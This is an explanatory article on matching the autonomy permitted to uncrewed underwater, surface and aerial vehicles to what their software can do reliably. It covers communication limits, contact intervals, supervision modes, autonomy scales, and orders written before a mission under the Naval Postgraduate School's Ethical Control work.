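# Matching permitted autonomy to capability in underwater drones and over-the-horizon systems

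## What it means to be beyond an operator's reach

An uncrewed vehicle carries no people. A person at a distance, software on board, or both may steer it. The vehicle's permitted autonomy is the share of control that the people responsible for it leave to the software, and ideally it would match what the software does reliably. If the vehicle stays in sight and on a good radio link, those people can correct a poor match while it operates. Under water or past the horizon they often cannot, because hours or days may pass before anyone learns what the vehicle has done. The delay depends on the kind of vehicle and the physics of its communication link.

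### The vehicles

An uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV) is any craft that works below the surface without a crew. The remotely operated vehicle (ROV) is the kind under the closest control. A cable connects it to a ship or platform, carrying power down and video up, and a pilot steers it throughout. *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain* (Furgolle, 2026) traces civilian ROVs to the oil industry of the 1970s and 1980s, which had begun to work offshore fields too deep for divers. Pilots still use them mainly for jobs that need careful control, such as inspecting pipelines or installing equipment on the seabed.

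An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) has no cable. It runs on batteries and follows a plan that its operators load before launch, usually to map the seabed, inspect a structure or look for mines. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (Xu, Irigoien and Alouini, 2024) reports that small AUVs can run for hours and large ones, over 500 kg, for days. The underwater glider is a slower AUV that mostly does without a propeller. It makes itself slightly heavier or lighter than the water, and small wings turn the sinking and rising into forward motion at a quarter to half a metre per second. This takes so little energy that a glider can measure temperature and salinity for weeks or months on one charge.

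Uncrewed surface vessels (USVs) are boats used for survey, research and naval surveillance. Long-range drones are aircraft flown beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), or farther than the pilot can see, to inspect power lines, deliver goods or patrol a coast.

The word "autonomous" in AUV overstates how independent these vehicles are. Furgolle judged in January 2026 that they remain largely pre-programmed, reacting to their surroundings within set parameters, and that specialists still dispute how much independence a vehicle needs to be called autonomous.

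### Why seawater cuts the link

Radio fails first underwater because salt makes seawater a conductor, and a radio wave loses energy by driving currents in a conductor. The skin depth is the distance over which the wave's field falls to about 37 percent of its strength. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (Omeke, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical seawater conductivity of 4 siemens per metre. At that conductivity, the skin depth is roughly 250/√f metres, where f is the frequency in hertz, or 25 centimetres at 1 MHz and 2.5 metres at 10 kHz.

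Lower-frequency radio signals penetrate deeper into water. Very low frequency signals, from 3 to 30 kHz, reach a few tens of metres according to Furgolle, but they need antennas at least several kilometres long. At the extremely low frequencies below that band, Omeke and colleagues put the data rate at bits per minute. A small vehicle might receive such a signal but could not answer, since it has no room for the transmitter.

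Light carries far more data than sound, but only over short distances. In ideal conditions an optical modem can send more than a gigabit per second over 100 metres, but Omeke and colleagues give a typical range of 10 to 20 metres in ocean water and only centimetres in the murkiest coastal water. The two modems must also point at each other.

That leaves sound, which travels well in water but slowly, at about 1,500 metres per second, 200,000 times slower than radio in air. Water absorbs high frequencies faster than low ones, so long-range links have to use low frequencies, which offer little bandwidth for data. In shallow water, echoes from the surface and the bottom spread each signal over more than 100 milliseconds. Ships, breaking waves and snapping shrimp add noise.

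Published data rates for acoustic links vary widely. Xu and colleagues tabulate up to 100 kilobits per second within 1 km and about 10 kilobits per second between 5 and 100 km. Elsewhere in the same survey, they give only tens to hundreds of bits per second for low-frequency links over tens of kilometres. *A Comprehensive Review of Bio-Inspired Approaches to Coordination, Communication, and System Architecture* (2026) gives a range of 10 bits to 100 kilobits per second for distances of 100 metres to 20 km. The low figures are the safer basis for planning if the link must work in poor conditions. *Towards Real-Time Interpolation for Enhanced AUV Deep Sea Mapping* (2025) lists 10 terabits per second for a fibre-optic tether and 10 kilobits per second for an acoustic link, a billionfold difference that explains why an ROV pilot can watch live video and an AUV operator cannot.

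At 1,500 metres per second, an acoustic message takes 10 seconds to reach a vehicle 15 km from its ship, and the reply takes another 10. A one-megabyte image from the vehicle's camera is 8 million bits, so sending it to the operator at 1 kilobit per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 13 minutes. Furgolle gives 5 to 10 knots as the usual cruising speed of underwater drones. At 5 knots, the vehicle would travel about 20 km during the transmission and could well leave acoustic range before the image was complete. Omeke and colleagues put a modem's power consumption while transmitting at 10 to 100 watts. Even at 10 watts, sending the image would use 22 watt-hours, more than twice the battery capacity of the smallest underwater sensors they describe.

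Because acoustic bandwidth is limited, underwater vehicles send text. Furgolle describes onboard processors that classify an object on sonar, locate it and report the result in a short acoustic message. *Semantic Communication for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) generalises this approach to transmitting only what matters to the task. This is a sensible use of the channel, but it makes supervision harder because the operator receives the software's conclusion without the evidence behind it. The same software that may have made a mistake also selects what the operator sees.

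For anything larger, the vehicle has to get an antenna into the air. It can surface, raise a mast, release a buoy or tow an antenna at shallow depth, though Furgolle considers the last three not particularly suitable for small vehicles. Seabed relay networks can extend contact where they exist. A vehicle could also recharge and exchange data at a docking station without surfacing, but Xu and colleagues knew of no commercial docking product in late 2024.

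### Over the horizon

Above water, radio works well until the Earth gets in the way. A straight line from an antenna at height h touches the Earth's surface at a distance of √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius. Air bends radio waves slightly downward, and engineers allow for this by using four-thirds of the true radius. With two antennas the distances add up, and with heights in metres the greatest range in kilometres is

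d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

Standards bodies round the constant slightly differently. An International Telecommunication Union recommendation (ITU, 2019) uses 4.1, while ATIS's telecommunications glossary entry *radio horizon range (RHR)* uses 2.23 nautical miles, or 4.13 km.

Suppose a shore station has a 25-metre mast and a USV carries its antenna 4 metres above the water. The range is 4.12 × (5 + 2), or about 29 km, which a boat doing 30 knots will cover in half an hour. Raising an antenna helps only slowly, because range depends on the square root of its height. A drone at 100 metres could stay in contact with the same mast out to about 62 km. These are best cases for the frequencies that carry useful amounts of data. Shortwave radio, below about 30 MHz, can bounce off the upper atmosphere and go much farther, but at much lower data rates.

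Distance from the operator hardly matters any more for a craft on the surface with a working satellite terminal. In 2025, NIWC Atlantic, a US Navy engineering centre, monitored a small solar-powered USV called Lightfish around the clock on its Atlantic voyage.

A satellite link can fail even without an enemy. *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by Marine Link, drew on internal Navy documents about tests off California. In August 2025 a global outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, left two dozen uncrewed boats drifting without contact for almost an hour. In April of that year the network had struggled because controlling several vehicles at once took so much data. In war, an opponent can also jam the link by flooding its frequencies with noise, and a provider can withdraw it. Reuters had earlier reported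 that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, switched off Starlink access for Ukrainian troops during an advance. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told Reuters that the benefits of a cheap service available everywhere outweigh these vulnerabilities. He may well be right about the purchase, but an operator still cannot count on having the link when it is most needed.

Sometimes the operator gives up the link by choice. Any transmission can reveal a vehicle's position, so a vehicle that must stay hidden stays silent. Airtime also costs money and transmitting drains the battery, so the owner of a small vehicle may settle for a short report every few hours.

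### Reach as a matter of time

A link that works is not enough for control. Operator reach means the conditions in which a human can learn what a vehicle is doing and change it in time to matter. The test is a sum of delays:

wait for the next contact + time to send the report + time for a person to decide + time to send the correction + time for the vehicle to respond < time until the harm

Even with a perfect acoustic link and no wait for contact, an operator could not steer the vehicle 15 km from its ship around an obstacle that its sonar detects 100 metres ahead. A 1,000-bit report takes one second to transmit and ten to travel. If the operator thinks for 30 seconds, and a command of the same length takes another 11 seconds to arrive, the vehicle can't begin to turn until 52 seconds after detection. At 5 knots, it reaches the obstacle in 39 seconds. If the same vehicle were drifting toward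 a shipping lane two hours away, the operator could easily correct its course.

Whether a vehicle is within reach therefore depends on both the link and the hazard. An operator can be close enough in communication time to handle a slow problem on a vehicle but not a fast one on the same vehicle at the same moment. This is why *Semantic Communication for the Internet of Underwater Things* treats acoustic delay as an obstacle to closed-loop control, in which each command depends on the result of the last.

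### Contact intervals

For most underwater vehicles, the first term in that sum, the wait, is by far the largest. The contact interval is the time between two moments when operator and vehicle can exchange messages. It is close to zero for a USV while its satellite link holds, and long by design for a glider. NCCOS, the coastal science arm of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), says the widely used Slocum glider surfaces after every 4 to 6 hours under water. Teledyne Marine gives 8 to 12 hours for its Redwing glider, which then fixes its position by GPS and contacts its pilot through the Iridium satellite network. Marine Technology News reports that the gliders the US Navy and NOAA use to measure the sea beneath hurricanes surface several times a day, even during the storm.

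| Vehicle | Typical contact interval | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ROV on a cable | None: contact is continuous | Xu and colleagues |
| USV with a satellite link | Near zero; almost an hour in the August 2025 outage | Marine Link |
| Slocum glider | 4 to 6 hours | NCCOS |
| Redwing glider | 8 to 12 hours | Teledyne Marine |
| AUV that stays submerged and out of acoustic range | The whole mission: hours to days | Mission lengths from Xu and colleagues |

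A glider's pilot can control it while it is at the surface. *A Day in the Life of an Autonomous Glider* (Wang, 2021) describes shore staff directing a NOAA glider in real time during those minutes. The rest of the pilot's job is planning. According to NOAA, the pilot sends a dive plan by satellite and checks that the glider is on course before it dives again.

Long intervals between contacts are tolerable for gliders largely because they are slow. At its average speed of 0.4 metres per second, a Redwing covers 11 to 17 km from one contact to the next. An AUV at 5 knots would cover 74 km in eight hours, and the error in its position estimate would grow throughout.

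### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and military planners usually sort human supervision into three modes. With a human in the loop, a person controls the vehicle or approves its significant actions. With a human on the loop, the vehicle acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the vehicle needs no human input, although it may still accept commands.

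The US Navy officers Landreth and Pfau applied these modes to UUVs that a future attack submarine might launch. They assumed that one operator could handle one vehicle in the loop, three on the loop (a figure they call a first approximation) and 18 out of it. In their model, eight vehicles and four crews scanned 240 miles a day with operators in the loop and 659 with operators on it. Taking the operators out of the loop added no distance, but it cut the number of crews needed from four to two. Space inside a submarine is scarce, so the calculation shows why a navy would want to loosen supervision whether or not the software was capable enough to justify it.

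The equations listed with the model cover scanning, availability, charging and crews, but not communication delay. Landreth and Pfau recognise the problem in their text, where they write that the continuous global control possible with aerial drones "will not transfer to UUVs", and they expect contact at longer range to consist of infrequent status updates. But their on-the-loop vehicles prompt the operator when they need direction, which is useful only if the answer comes back soon.

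An older scale makes the dependence on time explicit. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) reproduces four levels from a US programme for uncrewed combat aircraft. Above manual operation is "management by consent", in which the system recommends actions and prompts the operator for decisions. Next is "management by exception", roughly supervision on the loop, in which the system acts by itself when events move too fast for a person, and the operator may override it "within defined time lines". The top level, full autonomy, has the same description without the override. If the contact interval is longer than the time line, the override expires before the operator knows there is anything to override, so management by exception becomes full autonomy in practice.

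Suppose that a fault is equally likely to occur at any point in a contact interval of length T, and that it causes harm after a time τ, shorter than T. The operator can learn of the fault before it causes harm only if the next contact falls within τ, which happens in a fraction τ/T of cases. For a glider that surfaces every six hours and a fault that causes harm in ten minutes, the fraction is 10/360, or under 3 percent. For a fault that takes an hour, it is 17 percent. Both figures overstate the operator's chance of preventing harm, since they leave no time to think or to send the correction. An organisation could list such a glider as supervised, with a qualified pilot on shift day and night, and the pilot would still be unable to prevent harm from nearly every fast failure.

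Surfacing more often shortens T, but it takes survey time and energy and exposes the vehicle to passing ships. Asking permission has similar drawbacks. *Advancing Shared and Multi-Agent Autonomy in Underwater Missions* (Grimaldi, Cernicchiaro and colleagues, 2025) simulates a pair of AUVs that can refer an unfamiliar object either to a human, through an optical link at a docking station, or to the other vehicle for a closer look. In a real mission with that arrangement, a vehicle that needs consent has to stay near the dock, travel back to it, or go without an answer.

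Supervising a distant vehicle still has some use. According to the National Research Council's report, each activity in a mission can have its own degree of autonomy, so a single level describes the whole vehicle poorly. A glider's pilot is on the loop for the route across an ocean basin, where errors build up over days, but out of the loop for a collision in the middle of a dive.

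## Capability, permission and the gap between them

Whether a vehicle should decide something for itself depends both on how reliably its software makes that kind of decision and on whether someone with the authority to allow it has done so. The word "can" is used for both. "The drone can enter the harbour" may mean that it is able to find its way in, or that the harbourmaster has agreed.

### Capability

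Capability is what a system does reliably, stated for a given task, environment and failure rate. For example, a trial could test the claim that an AUV steers around fixed objects wider than two metres, in currents under one knot, and hits fewer than one in a thousand. The claim that it "can avoid obstacles" is too vague to test. The specific claim does not cover fishing nets, which are thin and move about, and the same AUV might do much worse with them.

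The failure rate needs a unit, which matters a great deal on long missions. Suppose a vehicle suffers a mission-ending fault once in every 1,000 hours on average, and the faults come at random. The chance of at least one during a mission of t hours is

1 − e^(−t/1000)

The chance of a fault is 0.2 percent on a two-hour dive and 33 percent on a 400-hour voyage. An owner would have an 82 percent chance of completing a hundred two-hour dives without a fault, and could easily conclude that the vehicle was ready for any mission, even though a third of its 400-hour voyages would fail.

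Anyone stating a system's capability also has to specify how much human help it includes. In June 2026 the company ACUA Ocean kept its USV PIONEER 16 to 20 nautical miles offshore for more than 100 hours, mapping the seabed while a second instrument took bearings on radio signals. MarineLink's *ACUA Ocean USV Collects 100 Hours of Continuous Multi-Domain Data* (2026) reports that staff in Plymouth monitored and controlled the boat throughout. The trial therefore measured what the boat and its control room can do together. It would take a separate trial to measure what the boat would do alone after losing the link.

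### Permission

Permission is what a responsible person or authority allows a given system to do, in a given place and period. It is a relation with several terms:

grantor G allows system S to do action A in place P during period T

If any of the terms changes, the permission may lapse even though the vehicle has not changed. Many vehicles also need permission from more than one party, which may include the owner, the insurer, a port and a coastal state. The vehicle may do only what all of them allow.

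A vehicle's permission to operate can change while its capability stays the same. In June 2026 the Norwegian Offshore Directorate, a state agency, began mapping the northern Norwegian Sea with its own HUGIN Superior, an AUV that works at depths of up to 6,000 metres. Norway had previously hired private contractors for this work, according to Marine Technology News' *Norway Deploys New Deep-Sea Mapping AUV on First Expedition* (2026). If the directorate moved the vehicle a few kilometres across a maritime boundary, over similar seabed at the same depth, its sonar, battery and navigation would work as before. But Norway's permission would not extend there, and the neighbouring state might have given none.

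The consequences can be serious even if the vehicle works perfectly. UNSW's *Uncharted Waters Legal Challenges of Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2025) warns researchers and businesses of delays, disputes and seizures in foreign waters. It notes that China seized a US Navy underwater vehicle in the South China Sea in 2016. According to Furgolle, the Chinese navy took it from close beside an American ship and returned it a few days later, by which time it had probably learned enough to advance its own drone programme.

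Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, draw the same distinction for robots in general, calling capability a property of the system and permission relational. But capability depends only on the system as long as the environment stays similar. If the water across the boundary were murkier or full of fishing gear, the AUV's capability would change along with its permission.

### Four combinations

The Norwegian expedition is the ordinary case of a vehicle that is both able and permitted to do its task. AUVs are best at mapping the seabed along planned lines, and here a government agency is doing that in its own country's deep-sea areas. Capability and permission still have to be kept matched, because a software update can change what the vehicle does reliably, and a move to a new area can change both that and what it is permitted to do.

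A vehicle may also be able to do something that nobody permits. In January 2008 the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute sent its Dorado AUV into the Monterey Canyon with an onboard planner that changed the vehicle's course and depth to stay with drifting layers of particles and decided when to open the water samplers. Most survey AUVs still follow fixed lines, which is understandable because ship time is expensive and a fixed plan is likely to produce the map the client ordered. But an AUV on fixed lines can cross a chemical plume without turning to follow it, and its owner discovers the plume only after recovering the vehicle.

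Sometimes the missing permission is legal. An Australian reef institute told InnovationAus that it could not get a permit for survey technology, although some of its sites had become too dangerous for divers. A government may also deliberately limit a weapon to less autonomy than its software could manage, so unused capability does not prove that someone made a mistake.

In the opposite mismatch, a vehicle has permission for something it cannot do reliably. Reuters reported such a case from a July 2025 US Navy test off California, which the Pentagon had meant to showcase its best autonomous boats. One boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit its starboard side, flew over its deck and landed in the water. Video described in The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) shows the first boat adrift and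 the second approaching at high speed and riding up on a wave. In another test weeks earlier, a support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, according to the OECD AI incident register's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025).

Testers have to let a vehicle attempt some things it has not yet proved it can do, or they would not learn whether it can. The accidents suggest that the Navy left too little space between the boats, and between the boats and people. The tests at least took place where crews could respond immediately. A boat disabled far from help might drift for hours in the path of other ships.

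The remaining case is a vehicle that is neither able nor permitted to perform a task. A small survey USV that comes across a person in the water, for example, would have no means of lifting them aboard, and its owner would be unlikely to authorise the software to manoeuvre close to a swimmer. There is no gap between ability and permission here, but the law of the sea obliges ships to help people in distress, and Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* raises the question of how an uncrewed craft could carry out that duty. At most, the USV could report the person's position and leave the rescue to others, and it would need a communications link to do so.

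### What a mismatch costs

A rough calculation shows how much permission a given ability deserves. Let p be the chance that the software fails on a mission, H the harm if it fails and nobody steps in, and V the extra value gained by letting the software decide. Let c be the share of failures that an operator catches in time. Permission is worth giving if

p (1 − c) H < V

Suppose letting an AUV choose its own route would add $50,000 of useful data per mission, and a failure would lose a $2 million vehicle. With no operator in reach, c is zero and the owner should accept a failure rate of up to 2.5 percent. If an operator could catch nine failures in ten (c = 0.9), the acceptable rate would rise to 25 percent. The owner may therefore be right to permit the same software only when an operator is within reach. In the earlier example of a ten-minute fault on a glider that makes contact every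 six hours, c is under 3 percent, so having a pilot on duty raises the acceptable rate only from 2.5 to 2.6 percent.

The people who decide how much autonomy to permit rarely bear all the consequences. An owner has a reason to permit too much, because it profits from the data while other seafarers carry part of the risk. Regulators answer for accidents but seldom for surveys that never happened, so they may lean towards permitting too little. Accidents are also more visible than missed data. News organisations publish video of drone boats colliding, but there is no comparable record of the data a vehicle would have collected if its owner had let it change course.

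### Autonomy scales

Engineers often describe autonomy with a single number. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani, 2020) reviews four of the scales engineers use.

The best known scale is Sheridan's, which ranks systems on ten levels by who makes the decision. At level 1 the operator does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests a single action, at level 5 it carries out that action if the operator approves, and at level 6 the operator has a limited time to veto it. From level 7 the computer acts first and reports afterwards, and at level 10 it ignores the operator. A vehicle that is out of contact does nothing at level 5, because the operator can't approve the action. At level 6 the operator can't veto it, so level 6 becomes level 7, just as management by exception becomes full autonomy.

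Clough's Autonomous Control Level chart, designed for aerial drones, assigns higher levels to aircraft with more functions. A radio-controlled aircraft is at level 0, and one that follows a pre-planned mission is at level 1. Level 2 adds switching between plans prepared in advance, levels 3 to 5 add the ability to handle faults and unexpected events, and levels 6 to 9 add cooperation among several aircraft. An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) working alone therefore cannot pass level 5, however good its decisions.

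The other two scales give a vehicle three scores, plotted as a triangle. MAP, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, scores movement, energy supply and self-protection. The Draper Laboratory's scale covers intelligence as well as autonomy. It rates awareness of the surroundings by the number of sensors and how the system combines their data, so a vehicle could score well for carrying sensors whose readings its software cannot interpret.

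Atyabi and colleagues tried MAP, Draper's scale and Clough's chart on three imaginary AUVs. Each AUV had to travel from one point to another by way of two more, through a strong current and past obstacles. The first planned and replanned its own route, the second planned its route but left any rescheduling to an operator, and the third was entirely controlled by a human. They judged that none of the scales truly brought out the differences. Draper's gave all three vehicles the same triangle because it scores what a vehicle gets done, whether software or a person does it. MAP did separate them, but only under the best conditions, when the human-controlled AUV had constant and reliable communication.

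Three imaginary vehicles scored by the reviewers themselves are weak evidence of how the scales perform in practice. But the flaw in Draper's scale follows from its definition, and it is serious under water. An AUV with a perfect link and a skilled pilot would score the same as one that needed neither, and their scores would differ only after the link failed.

Even with a better scale, it would be hard to rate a vehicle with one number because, as the National Research Council pointed out, each activity can have its own degree of autonomy. An analyst could score a hypothetical mine-hunting AUV function by function on Sheridan's scale, once for ability and once for permission.

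| Function | Highest level at which the software is reliable | Level the owner permits |
|---|---|---|
| Holding depth and course | 7 | 7 |
| Steering round an obstacle | 7 | 7 |
| Changing route to follow a find | 7 | 4 |
| Classifying an object on sonar | 4 | 7 |

Both columns average 6.25, so an average would hide the mismatches between capability and permission. Averaging ranks is doubtful, but reducing the vehicle to a single level requires something similar. The AUV has to leave a promising find behind because no one is there to approve a detour. It may also dismiss a mine as a rock, relying on a classification that a person should have checked. A single level is also ambiguous, since "Level 7" might describe what the software can do, what its owner allows, or what its seller hopes it can do.

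### Where capability stands

In a January 2026 study, Furgolle found that underwater drones are still largely pre-programmed and placed them at levels two and three of a scale on which a cabled ROV is at zero. At the top of the scale is a drone that could work with other drones to handle a complex mission as well as a human crew. Furgolle calls the technology for fully autonomous operations "embryonic" and thinks the move from automation to autonomy has barely begun.

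Existing vehicles are not simple. Furgolle credits modern ones with planning routes, adjusting them to what the sensors find, avoiding obstacles and fixing their position by the shape of the seabed. But several shortcomings remain, and full autonomy would require solving them together:

- Navigation is still difficult for a vehicle that leaves its programmed route. Inertial sensors, sonar that measures speed and acoustic beacons have all improved, but Furgolle expects full autonomy to need a combination of methods, including mapping the surroundings while moving through them.
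- Most vehicles run on batteries, which limit both their range and the power available for sensors and computers.
- Software that recognises objects lags behind its counterparts on land and in the air, so a vehicle may collect a good sonar image without being able to tell what is in it.
- Good decisions probably require charts of the seabed, currents and water temperature made beforehand. Survey ships take years to gather these data, and governments often keep them secret.
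- Communications are too limited for people ashore to make up for the rest.

The largest military underwater drones are less proven than their publicity suggests. Furgolle notes that many are still demonstrators or in early trials, and that their capabilities have not been proven in operations.

Some of these reasons will become outdated sooner than others. According to Furgolle, progress in decision-making depends largely on agentic AI, meaning AI that plans and acts over many steps, and that field is moving quickly. Better software could soon improve object recognition and replanning, but it will not enable radio communication through seawater or provide charts that other navies keep secret.

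Furgolle also distinguishes endurance, the ability to operate for a long time far from supplies, from mission autonomy, the ability to carry out the task without outside help. Most of the impressive underwater results of 2025 and 2026 concern endurance or hull strength. Ocean News & Technology's *Deep Venture AUV Reaches Full Ocean Depth In WHOI-JPL Collaboration* (2026) reports that Deep Venture, an AUV that the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution developed with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, is rated to 11,000 metres. This lets it reach the deepest parts of the ocean. The rating is evidence that the vehicle can withstand the pressure there, but it says little about mission autonomy, because a vehicle can reach the bottom of a trench by following a very simple plan.

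Envoy, a Canadian AUV powered by a hydrogen fuel cell, stayed submerged on a test mission for 385 hours, or 16 days, and covered 2,023 km. It averaged a little under 3 knots and turned or manoeuvred more than 4,000 times, about once every six minutes. Marine Technology News' *Cellula Robotics, DRDC Advance Long-Endurance AUV Development Through Sustained* (2026) rightly presents the turns as a tougher test of energy use than a straight run. They are not evidence of judgement, since a vehicle can make 4,000 turns from a preset list. Envoy does weaken one of Furgolle's reasons, the limits of batteries, but it makes the others more pressing, because a vehicle that stays down longer has more time to meet something its plan does not cover.

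The US Navy's drone landings are better evidence of mission autonomy because the aircraft had to decide how to land on a moving target, with little time and no help. In October 2026 the Naval Air Warfare Center Aircraft Division announced that a drone had flown mission tasks and landed on a pitching vessel at sea without GPS or a pilot (Seapower, *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships*, 2026). The drone's camera detects the ship's shape, and the software predicts the rise and fall of the deck so the aircraft can land gently. Engineers first tested the software indoors over a scale model of a patrol craft.

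The announcement omits the number of landings, the sea state and the failure rate, so it lacks the information needed for a capability statement of the kind defined above. The Navy says the software is now ready for operational testing, which has not yet begun. The result also transfers poorly to underwater work, since a camera that can recognise a ship through clear air would see very little in murky water.

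The shipbuilder HII delivered two autonomous Romulus-25 surface boats and tested them at sea in December 2025 under a US defence contract. MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* (2026), based on the company's announcement, lists seakeeping trials, tests in degraded conditions and government-led assessments of the boats' autonomy. Government involvement makes those assessments more informative than a company demonstration. The Pentagon's recognition in August 2026 covered the completed project and its technical objectives, but did not include a failure rate in busy water.

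Seck (2026), in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats*, reported in October that one of the Navy's medium uncrewed surface vessels was deploying for the first time. The deployment is evidence of wider permission, but only the vessel's performance will show whether its capability has increased to match.

### Does permission lag behind ability?

Many people who work with uncrewed craft believe that the rules are holding back vehicles that are ready. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

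1. Uncrewed craft already do useful work at sea every day.
2. Lawmakers wrote most of the rules that apply to them for ships with crews.
3. Some of those rules call for things that only a crew can do, so a vehicle falls short of them however well it performs.
4. Better performance therefore brings a vehicle no closer to permission until someone changes the rules.
5. Rules change more slowly than vehicles improve, so the gap will widen.

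The early premises are well supported. *Maritime Autonomy's Legal Crossroads*, Zoldi's report on a panel of regulators, lawyers and a company executive, describes robots that survey seabeds and inspect infrastructure under rules that assume a person on the bridge with binoculars. Global ECCO also finds very few laws written specifically for uncrewed systems, and cites the duty to keep a lookout as one that fits them badly.

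However, the first premise also limits the argument. If uncrewed craft work every day, somebody is permitting them to, so the argument can apply only to new uses or to places where the authorities are stricter. The third premise is strongest for surface vessels, which share the water with crewed ships and have the same duties. It is weaker for an AUV at 3,000 metres, where there is hardly anyone to look out for.

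Owners can limit a vehicle's autonomy even when the law does not require it. Schmitz (2025) studied why potential operators of a large modular underwater vehicle wanted autonomy for some purposes and human control for others. Schmitz assumes that people need a high degree of trust before they hand over control where they cannot step in. Owners' permission may also lag behind capability, but changing maritime law would not close that gap.

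Sceptics reply that the ability is overstated, and that permission seems slow only in comparison with the publicity. Much of the good news comes from organisations with something to sell or a programme to defend. The Navy announced its own drone landings, and HII announced the success of its own boats. Organisers also usually test one function at a time, under conditions they choose, and report that it worked without saying how often it failed. Human help may account for part of the result, as it did with PIONEER's 100 hours offshore. In the Navy's 2025 boat tests, something unplanned led to a collision, which Reuters, citing a dozen people familiar with the programme, called one of a series of setbacks.

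The reply is right that these demonstrations do not establish a failure rate, but neither does the collision. It involved boats from two manufacturers in a single test more than a year ago, so it is weak evidence about other vehicles or later software. Neither that collision nor one good landing would be enough on its own to decide whether to grant permission.

Both sides are right about different functions. Permission probably does lag behind capability for work in well-known environments where mistakes mainly harm the owner. For example, operators could let an AUV leave its survey line to follow a plume within a box of empty deep water. The worst likely result is a poor map or a lost vehicle, and Dorado did something similar in 2008. Long submerged transits are joining this group now that Envoy has shown that the energy supply can last.

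The sceptics have the better case on avoiding collisions in traffic, identifying unfamiliar objects and replanning a whole mission after an unexpected event. The published evidence is weakest for these functions, and mistakes in them can hurt people who never agreed to the risk. Landing a drone on a moving deck is an intermediate case. The Navy has shown that it can be done, and operational testing should show how often it fails.

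More time at sea would settle some of this. The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026) reports that seven companies began testing uncrewed systems at sea in the summer of 2026, and urges the Navy to make operational experiments routine. Such trials would help most if the Navy recorded every failure and human intervention, along with the conditions at the time, because the demonstrations so far have left out this data.

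## Permission written before departure

An operator who will be out of reach when a decision comes up can make it in advance. Advance authorisation is permission that a responsible person gives before departure, with conditions the vehicle checks on its own. Captains have long sailed under standing orders for much the same reason, but a captain can work out what the writer of an order would have wanted. A survey AUV has only the order and its sensors, so the writer has to spell out much that a captain would take for granted.

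### What goes into an order

A usable order has at least six parts:

- Goals are the results the vehicle should achieve, such as inspecting 30 km of cable.
- Allowed actions are the means it may use, such as circling back for a second look.
- Forbidden actions are means it may not use even if they would help, such as touching the cable.
- Limits of place and time set where it may act and for how long.
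- Conditions are facts it must confirm before acting, such as a battery charge above 40 percent.
- The expiry is the moment when the permission ends, whether or not the vehicle has finished.

A goal alone settles very little. An AUV with instructions to inspect a cable has a task, but it has no answer to whether it may leave its route to get a better view. The other five parts supply the answer:

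permitted = allowed, not forbidden, inside the limits, before the expiry, and with every condition confirmed

A vehicle that refrains by default acts only when the conditions of its permission are confirmed, so it treats an unknown condition as false. Suppose an AUV must stay within 50 metres of a charted line, and its position estimate may be wrong by 20 metres. It can be sure of obeying only while the estimate is within 30 metres of the line. If the possible error instead starts at zero and grows by one metre for every kilometre travelled, the AUV cannot confirm that it is inside the corridor after 50 km, even if it is exactly on the line. Whoever writes the permission has to plan for that, perhaps by allowing the vehicle to surface for a GPS fix.

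### The Ethical Control project

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School, the US Navy's graduate university, have worked out in detail one way to write such orders. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) traces the idea to two AUVs the school built. The first, Phoenix, went to sea in the mid-1990s with a program that reasoned from rules to actions. It worked, but the team realised they could not, in general, prove such a mission correct. For its successor, Aries, they used a fixed list of stages with fixed rules for moving between them, which let them check every possible outcome of a mission in advance.

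Neither vehicle had ethical constraints in its mission software. The group began working on such constraints in the 2010s. The arms manufacturer Raytheon funded the 2020 study, and one of the company's engineers co-wrote it. The study's central claim is that well-structured orders can give commanders confidence that distant vehicles will do what they are told and "will not do what they are forbidden to do".

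The person writing an order chooses from a fixed list of goals. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare* (Brutzman, 2020) defines twelve kinds. They include searching, meeting at a set place and time, changing position and sampling the environment, along with military goals such as attacking and jamming. The person writes the order as a structured text file in AVCL (Autonomous Vehicle Command Language). Software can check the file for missing entries and impossible values, then translate it for different makes of robot.

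Each goal leads to another, depending on how it ends. Brutzman's sample order looks like this:

| Goal | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search area A | Go to goal 2 | Go to goal 3 |
| 2. Take a sample in area A | Go to goal 3 | Return |
| 3. Search area B | Go to goal 4 | Go to goal 4 |
| 4. Make a rendezvous in area C | Return | Return |
| Return to the recovery position | Mission complete | Mission aborted |

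The full method adds a third result, called an exception. A vehicle that fails to deploy, for instance, might start troubleshooting, whereas after an exception it might hold and wait for instructions. *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017) uses this third branch when it would be unethical to continue, when a time limit has run out, or when the vehicle cannot determine whether it has succeeded. The last use is especially valuable out of contact, because the mission's author has to decide beforehand how the vehicle should handle that uncertainty.

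This structure keeps the number of possible missions small. The sample order can run in 18 ways. If each goal could also end in an exception, and every exception before the return leg sent the vehicle home, there would be 51. An order with eight goals and no repeats can run in at most 3⁸, or 6,561, ways. A computer can go through all of those in moments, and a person can read the order on one page. Brutzman and colleagues want officers to be able to say, before approving a mission, that their own teams could carry it out.

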